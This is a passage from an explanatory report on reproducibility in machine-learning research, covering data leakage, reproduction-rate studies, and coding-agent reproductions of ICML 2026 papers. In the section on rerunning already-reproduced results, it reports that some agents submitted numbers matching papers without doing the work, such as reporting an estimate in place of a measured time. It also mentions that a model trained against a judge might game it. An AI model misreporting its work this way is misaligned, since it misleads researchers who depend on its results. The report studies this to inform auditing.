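| Unrepresentative test data | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

The last type is leakage only in a loose sense, since nothing leaks into the model when the test is merely too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier researchers did not count it as leakage. They include it because it also produces a score that the model would not achieve on the cases the claim is about.

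Their main example is a 2016 paper on civil war by Muchlinski and colleagues. It compared a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, with three older models based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The random forest seemed far better. In an appendix to the preprint of their study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, trace what went wrong:

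1. Over 95 per cent of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. The paper did not mention this.
2. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They gave it the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war broke out.
3. The program therefore used the answer to fill in the variables from which the model was supposed to predict the answer.
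4. The invented values followed a pattern. For agricultural exports, one of the most important variables, the values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range.
5. A random forest can learn that a narrow range means peace. Logistic regression cannot, because it assumes that a variable steadily raises or steadily lowers the risk. The error therefore favoured the new method.

Kapoor and Narayanan reran the original analysis, then corrected it by estimating the missing test values from the training data alone. The scores are AUCs.

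| Model | Reported | Rerun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

After the correction, the random forest performs no better than the best of the older models. Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend the corrected figures as a measure of performance, because a test set with 95 per cent of its values missing is a poor test however one fills them in.

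They also ran a simulation to confirm the mechanism. They generated 2,000 artificial cases, half of them with a war, and one economic variable that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. With only this variable, even the best possible model would be right about 69 per cent of the time. They then deleted a growing share of the values, up to 95 per cent, and filled the gaps by the faulty method. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

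The error spread to two later studies, by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, which reused the data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Both also concluded that machine learning was far better than logistic regression. Wang's study was a published critique of the 2016 paper. Neither it nor a second critique identified the error, and Muchlinski and colleagues answered both with revised code that still contained it.

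Rerunning an analysis that contains data leakage can give exactly the published result. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran Colaresi and Mahmood's analysis, they got the published AUC of 0.91 for the main model, which fell to 0.75 after they corrected the leakage. For Wang's best models, they again got the published figure, 0.94. These reruns reproduced the results by Gundersen's definition. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a stricter definition, under which a finding is reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. They argue that otherwise even a result that depends on an outright bug would count as reproducible.

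To see how common leakage was, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for recent papers on predicting civil war and found 124 candidates. Twelve made predictions on separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed a clear advantage for complex machine learning over logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers.

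For other fields, they relied on existing reviews. The 2023 article counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. By May 2024, a running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The totals depend on how one counts. The 2022 preprint counted 329 affected papers, more than the 2023 article, though it drew on fewer reviews. It counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the 2024 list counts 16.

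The list includes only reviews that found problems, so these totals are not error rates. Some individual reviews found very high rates, including one that found problems in 156 of 171 papers that used machine learning to study law. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter article *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total of about 650 is probably a vast underestimate.

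These figures are weak evidence about papers at machine-learning conferences, where standard datasets come with a fixed division into training and test data. This prevents only some kinds of leakage. Raff and colleagues cite a study of malware detection that found researchers had mishandled the target false-alarm rate for three decades, letting information from the test data into their results.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage. They report that filling in the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. This is weak evidence that the sheet works, since they already knew the errors. They also concede that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

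### Undocumented choices and software versions

Many reproductions fail because the second team unknowingly does something different from the first. Henderson and colleagues tested PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The average score was 2,790 when the network that chooses the robot's actions had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. Both sizes were common in the literature, so a team that had to guess the size could easily have chosen the wrong one.

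A team that knows every setting in a paper may still get a different result if it uses different code. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm on the HalfCheetah task and, with networks of the same size, got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements that papers report. If a paper doesn't specify which implementation of TRPO it used for comparison, readers can't tell which one the new method beat.

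Authors often leave out such details. Coakley and colleagues found that only 1.7 per cent of the empirical papers from 2024 documented all seven items they looked for. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that papers on recommender systems usually omitted how long training lasted and how the authors decided when to stop. Data preparation can also involve undisclosed choices. In the civil war data that Muchlinski and colleagues released, 777 rows record "peace" where the original dataset has no entry for whether a war began. They did not share the code for this step, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not work out where the entries came from.

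Some researchers lose track of their own choices. Many work in computational notebooks, documents that let them run pieces of code separately and in any order. Raff and colleagues warn that this leads to subtle errors, because the figure on the screen may depend on a different sequence of steps from the one that runs when someone executes the notebook from top to bottom.

Software versions can also affect results. A program can stay the same while the libraries it relies on change, as with the random walk that changed between two versions of Python. Sometimes the old code then fails to run, which is at least obvious. A changed default setting or a different way of adding numbers is worse, because the program runs normally but gives a different result. Authors may also update their code after publication, so that the version a reader downloads is no longer the one used for the paper. Coakley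 and colleagues note that differences in hardware and software can change a paper's conclusion, particularly when the margin between two methods is small.

### Which causes released code exposes

Released code can expose some of these causes but not others, depending largely on whether the second team only runs the code or also reads and changes it.

| Cause | Effect of an exact rerun | How a second team could find it |
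|---|---|---|
| A lucky or selected run | Repeats the lucky score | Train with new seeds |
| Rounding and batch size | May change the score | Vary the hardware and batch size |
| A badly tuned baseline | Repeats the unfair comparison | Tune the baseline again |
| Data leakage | Repeats the inflated score | Read the code that prepares the data |
| Undocumented settings | Uses the right settings automatically | Compare the code with the paper |
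| Software versions | May fail or change the score | Install the versions the authors used, if they listed them |

Code is most useful for finding undocumented settings, because the program must contain them to run. It can also reveal leakage, but only if the authors release the data-preparation steps as well as the finished dataset. Readers can spot a weak baseline if the release includes the baseline and the settings the authors tried. They usually can't tell from the code whether the authors reported only a lucky run, since the code for the best of ten runs looks the same as the code for a single run. The code also doesn't record the load on a company's server.

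An exact rerun is therefore least useful for finding the errors that matter most. Missing settings make a paper hard to reproduce, but its conclusion may well be true. Lucky runs, weak baselines and leakage can make the conclusion false, and an exact rerun repeats them. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the released code and data to find the errors in the civil war papers, but they also had to look specifically for leakage. The two earlier critiques examined the 2016 paper closely but missed the leakage.

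## How often published results have been reproduced

Estimates of how often machine-learning results can be reproduced range from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the studies tested reproducibility. One team checked only whether released code could be built into a working program. One researcher reimplemented each method from the paper's text. Several teams have recently used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves over many steps.

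### The 70 per cent figure

In a 2016 survey published in *Nature*, more than 70 per cent of researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. This is the figure people quote most often, and the blog post *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (2026) opens with it as evidence that machine learning has a problem. But the survey covered scientists in general, and it counted researchers who had ever failed rather than attempts that failed, so it doesn't give a reproduction rate.

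Suppose each attempt fails with probability q, and a researcher makes n independent attempts over a career. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10 per cent and twelve attempts, this comes to

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

The survey's percentage alone cannot show how often attempts to reproduce a result succeed. It would be about 70 per cent if everybody had made a dozen attempts and nine in ten attempts had succeeded, but also if everybody had tried once and 70 per cent had failed.

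### Attempts by people

Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, computer scientists at the University of Arizona, ran the least demanding test. They looked for the code behind 601 computer-science papers and tried to build it, which means turning the source files into a working program, but did not check whether the program gave the published results. They succeeded with only about 32 per cent of the papers that relied on code, partly because many authors never supplied any. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) lists this figure next to the rates at which other teams repeated experiments, although a program that builds may still compute the wrong thing.

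Edward Raff tried over several years to reimplement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. In a study published in 2019, he reported that he had succeeded with 63.5 per cent, counting a paper as reproduced if about three-quarters of its claims held up. He had more success with papers that were easy to read and specified their hyperparameters, and less with papers full of equations.

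Help from the original authors also seems to make reproduction more likely. Gundersen and colleagues give Raff's success rate as 84 per cent after he had contacted the authors. Their help may not fully explain this rate, though, because authors who reply to questions about an old paper may also be the ones who documented it well.

Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's figure of 63.5 per cent is probably too high for the field as a whole. Raff chose papers relevant to JSAT, a software library he had written, so the sample leaned towards statistical methods he knew well, and programming each one made the next easier. Gundersen and colleagues also find it unclear how he decided whether an individual claim had been reproduced.

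Having the code does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced either. Mohammad Arvan, Luís Pina and Natalie Parde (2022) reproduced two of eight (25 per cent) language-processing papers with released code and data. A sample of eight cannot support much of a conclusion, since the 95 per cent interval around that rate runs from 3 to 65 per cent. Still, the rate is surprisingly low next to the 86 per cent that Gundersen and colleagues reproduced among papers with code and data.

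Gundersen and colleagues started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. Of the other 22, seven came with code and data and fifteen with data only. The team spent at most 40 working hours on each paper and did not contact the authors, reasoning that the documentation should contain everything necessary. They ran whatever code was available and wrote their own when there was none.

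The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so a single paper could contain dozens. They counted an experiment as agreeing with the original if its output was identical or if the same analysis led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every finished experiment agreed, a partial success if some did, and a failure if none did. If they could not finish any experiment, they recorded no result.

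| Authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The 86 per cent figure comes from six full or partial successes among seven papers. For papers with data only, the same calculation gives five out of 15, or 33 per cent. The rule is generous because it ignores experiments that the team never finished. The team completed only one of ten experiments for one paper counted as a full success, and four of 18 for another. It finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, none of which came with code.

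The difference between six in seven and five in fifteen is uncertain because the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 42 to almost 100 per cent for papers with code and from 12 to 62 per cent for the others. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 6 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). Authors who share their code may also do more careful work in general. Having the code very probably helps, but we can't tell from these papers how much.

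Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 kinds of problem and checked which were associated with failure to reproduce a paper. They could not reproduce any of the five papers where the online dataset differed from the one described, or any of the four where the authors did not explain how they had divided the data for training and testing. Problems with the code, such as an unspecified seed or an unclear version, mostly occurred in papers that the team did reproduce. They conclude that good documentation of the data matters more than good documentation of the code.

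The first half of that claim is plausible, but the second half is weaker than it looks. The team could find most of these faults only in shared code, and most papers with shared code were reproduced anyway. The team also ranked the problems using a statistical model with 20 variables for 22 papers, and tested it on the same papers they had fitted it to.

Since then, Coakley and colleagues have estimated that 64 per cent of AI papers were reproducible in 2024, but they inferred this from documentation and an earlier study's success rates without repeating any experiments.

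### The ICML 2026 event

All these studies were small because people had to do the work themselves. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an annual event at which researchers present such work, and its page *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year. Coding agents have made far larger attempts possible. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, datasets and code, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, invited anyone with an agent to help reproduce the papers accepted at ICML.

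Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide addressed to the agents themselves, sets out the procedure:

1. The agent reads the paper, along with any code that the authors have released, and works from a list of the paper's main claims.
2. It opens a public "logbook" with one page for each claim.
3. It runs the authors' code or, if they released none, writes its own. The logbook records each command, the scripts, the output and how long the run took.
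4. For each experimental claim, it runs at least one substantial test on rented hardware if this is feasible. If only a much smaller test is possible, it must label the test "toy" and explain why.
5. It publishes the logbook together with the scripts, data and results.

An automated judge then read each logbook and marked every claim as verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), these verdicts counted towards a public leaderboard, with $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions. The organisers read the winners' logbooks themselves before confirming the final places.

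Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML accepted this year. The judge accepted at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers, including 266 papers (12 per cent of the total) that participants fully reproduced. In 23 per cent of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining tests were inconclusive because the authors had not released something essential or the test was too small.

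Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which would be 16 per paper. The logbooks of the two leading participants covered about five claims each, so the total probably counts many claims more than once or includes claims that nobody tested.

"At least one verified claim" is a weak standard. A paper with five claims, each with an independent 13 per cent chance of being verified, would meet it about half the time. "Fully reproduced" is much stricter, but whether a paper meets it depends on how its claims are divided up and on whether anyone has the resources to test them all.

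The results also depended heavily on who did the testing. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second, rebuilt the leaderboard from public records. The leading participant had 1,770 of 1,941 claims verified (91 per cent), and ProCreations had 83 per cent. These rates are very high for an event in which nearly half the papers had no verified claims. The leaders may have had better agents, used more computing time, or picked papers whose claims were easy to check.

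The commenter found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The number of papers is close to Abid's count of 242 on which independent teams got conflicting results. The same language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook, so the conflicts did not come from using different judges.

One of them concerned a mathematical statement that, according to the paper, held for values of a quantity called α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested exactly 2/3 in networks of 60 different widths and found that the statement failed. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at only three widths. It also saw a near miss at 0.66, but attributed this to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as falsified in the first logbook and verified in the second. Each verdict was reasonable given the evidence in that logbook,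 and the commenter concluded that a verdict describes the logbook, not the paper. The first test was better because it included 2/3, the value on which the statement depended.

A verified claim and a falsified one each earned two points, a toy result one, and an inconclusive result none, so the scoring did not reward the better test. The advantage was that participants gained nothing by agreeing with the paper, but they had a reason to push for a definite verdict. Of ProCreations's 267 falsifications, 142 concerned claims that another logbook had verified word for word.

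Some falsifications were wrong, and Abid describes cases that a later review disproved. He says that humans are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour over long runs and judge non-numerical results. The event also uncovered real errors, several of which the papers' authors confirmed and began to correct. These included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the meaningless tokens that programs add to make texts equally long. The event also produced counterexamples that appear only in long runs.

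Tests at reduced scale are harder to interpret, because a method that fails one might still work at full scale. On a Hugging Face page about a method for working out where a photograph was taken, a participant concludes that a claimed result of 18 per cent "does not reproduce at reduced scale".

Some tests had almost nothing to do with the paper being tested. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper on a new way of running language models over long texts by giving an existing commercial model ten mathematics problems, twice each, and checking whether the second try helped. JIghomena labelled the test toy-scale and claimed no verified result, as the rules required. Even so, any count of the papers the event "examined" may include attempts like this one.

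### Two other tests of ICML 2026 papers

Two teams tried to reproduce papers from the same ICML conference and found very different rates. SAI, a research-reviewing company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to examine all 168 papers selected for oral presentation, the top 0.7 per cent of submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more"), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that SAI completed 105 reproductions. More than 40 per cent of the claims held up in 34 of these papers, and more than 80 per cent held up in only eight. The median paper had about 30 per cent of its claims confirmed.

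The denominator for these figures is uncertain. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article about AI tools that check published papers, gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. On that basis, the share above 80 per cent is about 9 per cent instead of 8. The article also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, although they would include one with 39 per cent of its claims confirmed.

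Both articles list mundane reasons for failure, such as missing files, broken software dependencies and incomplete instructions. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. 程 points out that a failed reproduction doesn't prove fraud, but also describes more serious discrepancies. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's weights, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31 per cent. SAI has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary reviewing misses such problems. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to want its full records.

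Cost also limits what agents can do. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at more than $100,000 each. Presumably few participants in the Hugging Face event spent close to that much.

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) got a much higher rate for papers from the same conference. They began with 742 papers that ICML had marked as spotlights, found 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical, and picked 50 of those at random. They then dropped six because code or other materials were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much computing power, and four because the experiments needed access to closed models. They took 1,463 results from the main tables of the remaining 36 papers.

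Five people, each working on a separate server with help from coding agents, reran the authors' code. They had to fix the seeds and the number of runs before seeing any scores, and they could not keep adjusting a procedure until it approached the published figure. Wang and colleagues counted a result as reproduced if the published figure fell within the 95 per cent prediction interval around the five new results, the range in which one further run would probably fall. If this interval was very narrow, they widened it to 1 per cent of the mean on either side.

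| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, with new figures close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Matched, with new figures further apart | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Could not run because of missing materials or faults in the code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Could not run because of cost or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

In total, 70.3 per cent of the results matched. Among those that ran, the share was 85 per cent.

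Wang and colleagues warn that this figure is not a rate for the conference as a whole. The 36 papers all had usable code and affordable experiments, and the team left out ablations and baseline results. Under their rule, the 76.4 per cent in the earlier invented example would count as reproduced, even though the new method's advantage over the baseline had almost vanished. The rule is also easier to satisfy when results are noisy, because noise widens the interval.

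### How well agents do the work

When an agent fails to reproduce a paper, the fault may be the agent's, so researchers have built tests of the agents. In an early one, OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to write all the code from scratch for 20 papers from ICML 2024. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 outcomes that a grader could mark separately. *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* reports that the best agent scored 21.0 per cent and human experts 41.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the humans attempted only three of the papers.

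Those scores are now out of date. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, specifically to reproduce papers. On papers it had not seen in training, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two much more general models. An automated judge supplied the reward during training. A model trained this way might learn to get high marks from the judge instead of learning to reproduce papers, but Hughes reports that the judge's marks agreed with human assessments.

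Agents can also achieve perfect scores if they choose their own targets. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs on four papers, in which an agent listed the claims it would try to match and then matched all 158. But the agent split the same paper into claims differently from run to run, and its numbers varied in how close they came to the original, so the perfect score does not mean that it reproduced everything in the four papers.

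#### Finding obstacles without running the code

Running experiments is expensive, so *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find obstacles to reproduction just by reading. Most researchers share their code on GitHub, a website where other users can publicly report problems as "issues". *ReproRepo* collected 7,553 issues from people who had tried to reproduce published work, covering 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026.

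The team gave each agent the paper and the code but hid the issues, removed the code's editing history and cut off internet access. If the authors had already dealt with an issue, the team used the version of the code from just before the user reported it. The agent then listed the problems a user would be most likely to encounter, and a separate language model compared the first ten with the hidden issues. A match was exact if the agent identified the same problem with the same trigger, and "semantic" if it found only something related, such as a fault elsewhere in the same evaluation program.

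OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, did best. On the ICLR 2026 papers, it found exact matches for 25.4 per cent of the issues, or 58.1 per cent when semantic matches are included. For 89.7 per cent of the papers, it found at least one problem that was the same as or related to a real one. Li and colleagues emphasise this last figure, but it drops to 59.7 per cent if only exact matches count. The judge was also GPT-5.5, which may have been lenient towards an agent running the same model.

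To test for false alarms, Li and colleagues ran the agents on code in which the authors had fixed a known problem. Codex still reported the fixed problem for only 3.5 per cent of the papers. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of false alarm. The ICLR papers had three or four known issues each, so if an agent lists ten problems, many of them must match no known issue. Some of these will be real obstacles that nobody has reported, and others will be false alarms.

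Li and colleagues included only papers with at least one issue about reproduction, so their figures don't show how common such problems are. Popular papers also attract more users and therefore more complaints. The types of complaint are more informative. In each group of papers, 52 to 59 per cent of the issues concerned an incorrect setup that caused no error message, so checking only that the code runs will miss the most common kind of problem.

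In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a random sample, so their figures are more representative of ordinary papers. Their agent checked 100 empirical papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025 against any released code. Of these, 87 had code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. It also reported 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper with code. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the more serious ones and judged 1.7 per cent to be incorrect, or 10 per cent to be either incorrect or trivial. This supports the discrepancies the agent reported, but not necessarily its failures to find code, since it could have overlooked some. A paper's results may also be reproducible if someone writes the missing code.

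#### Repeating results that people have already repeated

Wang and colleagues' 1,029 matched results are a good test for agents because people had already shown that each could be reproduced. They gave four models the papers, the authors' code, eight powerful GPUs and up to 24 hours per paper. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2 per cent of the results, while the weakest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reproduced 67.6 per cent.

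They then gave the same models better materials, which Opus 5 had prepared after working through each paper. These included repaired code, instructions for installing the right software, a script to launch each experiment and a guide explaining the choices Opus 5 had made. All four models then reproduced between 90.8 and 94.7 per cent of the results. This is close to the most one could expect, because even a faithful rerun will fall outside a 95 per cent interval up to about one time in twenty.

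Many of the original failures had small causes. In one paper, the code silently labelled all 10,000 test pictures as the same class. Gemini 3.8 Flash measured a loss of 8.898 with the original code and 2.288 with the repaired version, against 2.303 in the paper. Another paper did not explain how to combine four distances, and an agent reported their sum, 60, instead of their average, 15. With prepared materials, 813 failures across the four models became successes, but 136 successes became failures.

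Some agents also submitted numbers that matched the paper without doing the work. To catch this, Wang and colleagues had a separate AI auditor trace every number to the run that produced it. Codex, their main auditor, rejected 173 of the 869 matching results that Gemini 3.8 Flash had obtained from the original code. In one case, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, an estimate of how long the full dataset would take. Both numbers were within the accepted range, so checking the numbers alone would have missed the substitution.

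The auditors made mistakes too. Two people reviewed 818 of the outcomes and found 39 that should not have counted. Codex had missed eight of these and Claude had missed 15. The auditors also disagreed about Opus 5, for which Codex rejected 43 matching results from the original code and Claude rejected none. At the Hugging Face event, one automated judge examined several thousand logbooks, and people systematically checked only the winners' logbooks. The judge very likely made many more mistakes than anyone has found.

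### Comparing the rates

The table also includes the earlier version of Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' study of recommender systems.

| Attempt | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | 601 computer-science papers | The code was available and could be built | 32% of papers that relied on code |
| Raff | 255 machine-learning papers | About 75% of claims held up with new code | 63.5% |
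| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 recommender algorithms | The team could reproduce the algorithm with reasonable effort | 39% |
| Arvan and colleagues | 8 language-processing papers with code and data | The authors' materials gave the published results | 25% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 7 highly cited papers with code and data | At least one experiment agreed within 40 hours | 86% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 15 highly cited papers with data only | The same | 33% |
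| PaperBench | 20 ICML 2024 papers | Marks earned by the best agent in 2025, writing its own code | 21% |
| *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* | 158 claims from 4 papers | The agent matched the claims it had listed | 100% |
| Hugging Face event | 2,226 ICML 2026 papers | Participants fully reproduced the paper | 12% |
| Hugging Face event | The same | The judge accepted at least one claim | 51% |
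| SAI | 105 ICML 2026 papers | More than 80% of claims held up | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers | The published figure lay within the range of five reruns | 70.3% |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because some are shares of papers and others are shares of claims, single numbers or marks. The way papers were chosen also raises some rates and lowers others. Gundersen and colleagues took famous papers, Raff took papers close to his own expertise, and Wang and colleagues dropped those with missing code or expensive experiments. Participants in the Hugging Face event chose which papers to reproduce.

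The reproduction rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Gundersen and colleagues got at least one experiment to agree in 11 of the 22 papers they studied, or 50 per cent, but only six papers, or 27 per cent, met their standard for full success. If success required finishing every experiment and having all of them agree, only one paper, or 5 per cent, would qualify.

The rates also mix faults in the papers with faults in the attempts to reproduce them. Given only the authors' code, Wang and colleagues' agents failed to reproduce 11 to 32 per cent of results, all of which people had already reproduced. An agent with the same weaknesses would make up to a third of a sound set of papers look wrong. Errors shared by a paper and its rerun can instead inflate the rates, since rerunning code with data leakage counts as a success in most rows of the table.

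Comparisons within a study are more informative because the same people apply the same test to both groups. The best is Wang and colleagues' comparison of the authors' code with the prepared materials, because it used the same papers and agents for both. It shows that how well even a sound result reproduces depends partly on the instructions that come with the code.

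## Releasing code and instructions

When authors say they have released their code, they may mean a package that retrains the model with one command, or a web page where they promise to post the files later. Released code can replace some of what peer review does only if readers can run it and it does what the paper describes.

### What a full release contains

According to the NeurIPS guidelines for authors, a good release should include code for training and testing the model and a list of the other software the code needs. The package should run on its own, or the authors should explain why it can't, for instance because it needs special hardware. A new dataset should have a licence and a permanent identifier, and be in a repository that will preserve it.

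In its 2022 checklist guidelines, NeurIPS also asks for the exact commands that produce the main results, including those for the baselines, which authors can easily forget. A full release also includes the trained weights, so readers can test the model that produced the published score.

A partial release can still be useful:

| What the authors release | What an outsider can do | What remains unchecked |
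|---|---|---|
| Training code, test code and data | Retrain the model with new seeds and see how much the score varies | The particular model behind the published score |
| Test code, test data and weights | Confirm the published score and try the model on new inputs | How the authors trained the model, and on what data |
| Code without data | Look for mistakes and run the method on other data | The published numbers |
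| Data without code | Write new code from the paper's description | Whether a different result is the fault of the old code or the new |
| The model's answers and the scoring code | Recalculate the score | Whether the model really gave those answers |

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had public training code and 45 per cent had test code, but only 20 per cent had weights. For most papers, then, readers can test the published score only by training the model again.

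### How many papers come with code

The most encouraging figures come from Coakley and colleagues, whose survey of conference papers appeared in June 2026. They gave a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of each paper and asked whether it provided open code. A link to a repository counted as a yes, and so did a clear statement that the code was public or in the supplementary material. A promise to release code later did not count. The percentages are shares of empirical papers:

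| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items the survey looked for | 8% | 43% |

The language model slightly overcounted the papers with code. Coakley and colleagues checked 160 papers by hand, and the error rates they found for the model imply that it identified code in 81 of them, while the human checkers identified it in 74. If the model made errors at the same rate throughout, the 2024 figure should be about 63 per cent instead of 69. Such errors are far too small to explain the increase since 2014.

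The survey compared academic papers with those that had at least one author from industry. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but industry papers have been ahead on most items since 2018. Over the whole period, industry was ahead in 200 of 378 comparisons, a difference small enough to be chance. Academic papers still shared code more often at all five conferences in 2024. Coakley and colleagues note that industry's share of papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Industry's improvement may therefore come from companies publishing fewer of the papers whose code they want to keep private, rather than from greater openness.

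#### The estimate that 64 per cent of papers are reproducible

Coakley and colleagues combined these shares with the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' trial, which were 86 per cent for papers with code and data and 33 per cent for papers with data only. In 2024, 64 per cent of papers had both and 27 per cent had only data, so the estimate is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives 28 per cent for 2014. The other 9 per cent of the 2024 papers used private data, and the calculation in effect counts them as failures. Leaving them out would raise the 2024 estimate to 70 per cent.

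The two success rates are a much bigger problem because they come from small samples, 6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15. Coakley and colleagues used Wilson's method, which gives 95 per cent intervals of 49 to 97 per cent and 15 to 58 per cent. If both rates were at the bottom of their intervals, the estimate would be 35 per cent, and if both were at the top, it would be 78 per cent. The two rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even a narrower range would leave it unclear whether most papers are reproducible. Counting only the trial's full successes lowers the estimate to about 48 per cent.

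The calculation also assumes that code makes as much difference now as it did for a few famous papers published between 2012 and 2016. Few authors shared code then, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Now that sharing is normal, it is a weaker sign of a careful author. Because the calculation keeps the success rates fixed, the rise from 28 to 64 per cent reflects only the rise in sharing and is not evidence that results have become more reliable. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain".

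#### What happens when someone follows the links

Hicsonmez and colleagues found less code because they tried to download it. Their September 2026 study covers 55,377 papers published between 2021 and 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the two main computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A language model picked the link in each paper most likely to lead to the authors' code. A program then tried to download the repository, and the model examined the contents. They estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of papers had code available, depending on the conference.

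Their counts for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 show where the missing code goes:

- 84 per cent of papers had a link that the model took for the authors' code
- 62 per cent had a link to a repository that the program could download
- 49 per cent had a repository that contained training or test code

The gap between 69 and 49 per cent is mostly due to different definitions. Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers, which made up 6 per cent of the total in 2024. Including these and correcting for the language model's overcounting reduces their 69 per cent to about 59. The remaining ten points are close to the thirteen that Hicsonmez and colleagues subtracted after opening the repositories and finding no code. The match is rough because the surveys cover different sets of conferences and only Coakley and colleagues counted code in supplementary files.

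Older figures vary for similar reasons. Facebook AI's *new code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reported that about 75 per cent of NeurIPS 2019 papers had code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for only 38 per cent of NeurIPS 2021 papers. Code sharing is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years.

#### Did sharing fall in 2025?

Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. Their detailed counts support this for training code, but less clearly for code of any kind. The table compares each conference with its previous edition, which for ICCV was in 2023.

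| Conference | Month in 2025 | Training code | Training or test code |
|---|---|---|---|
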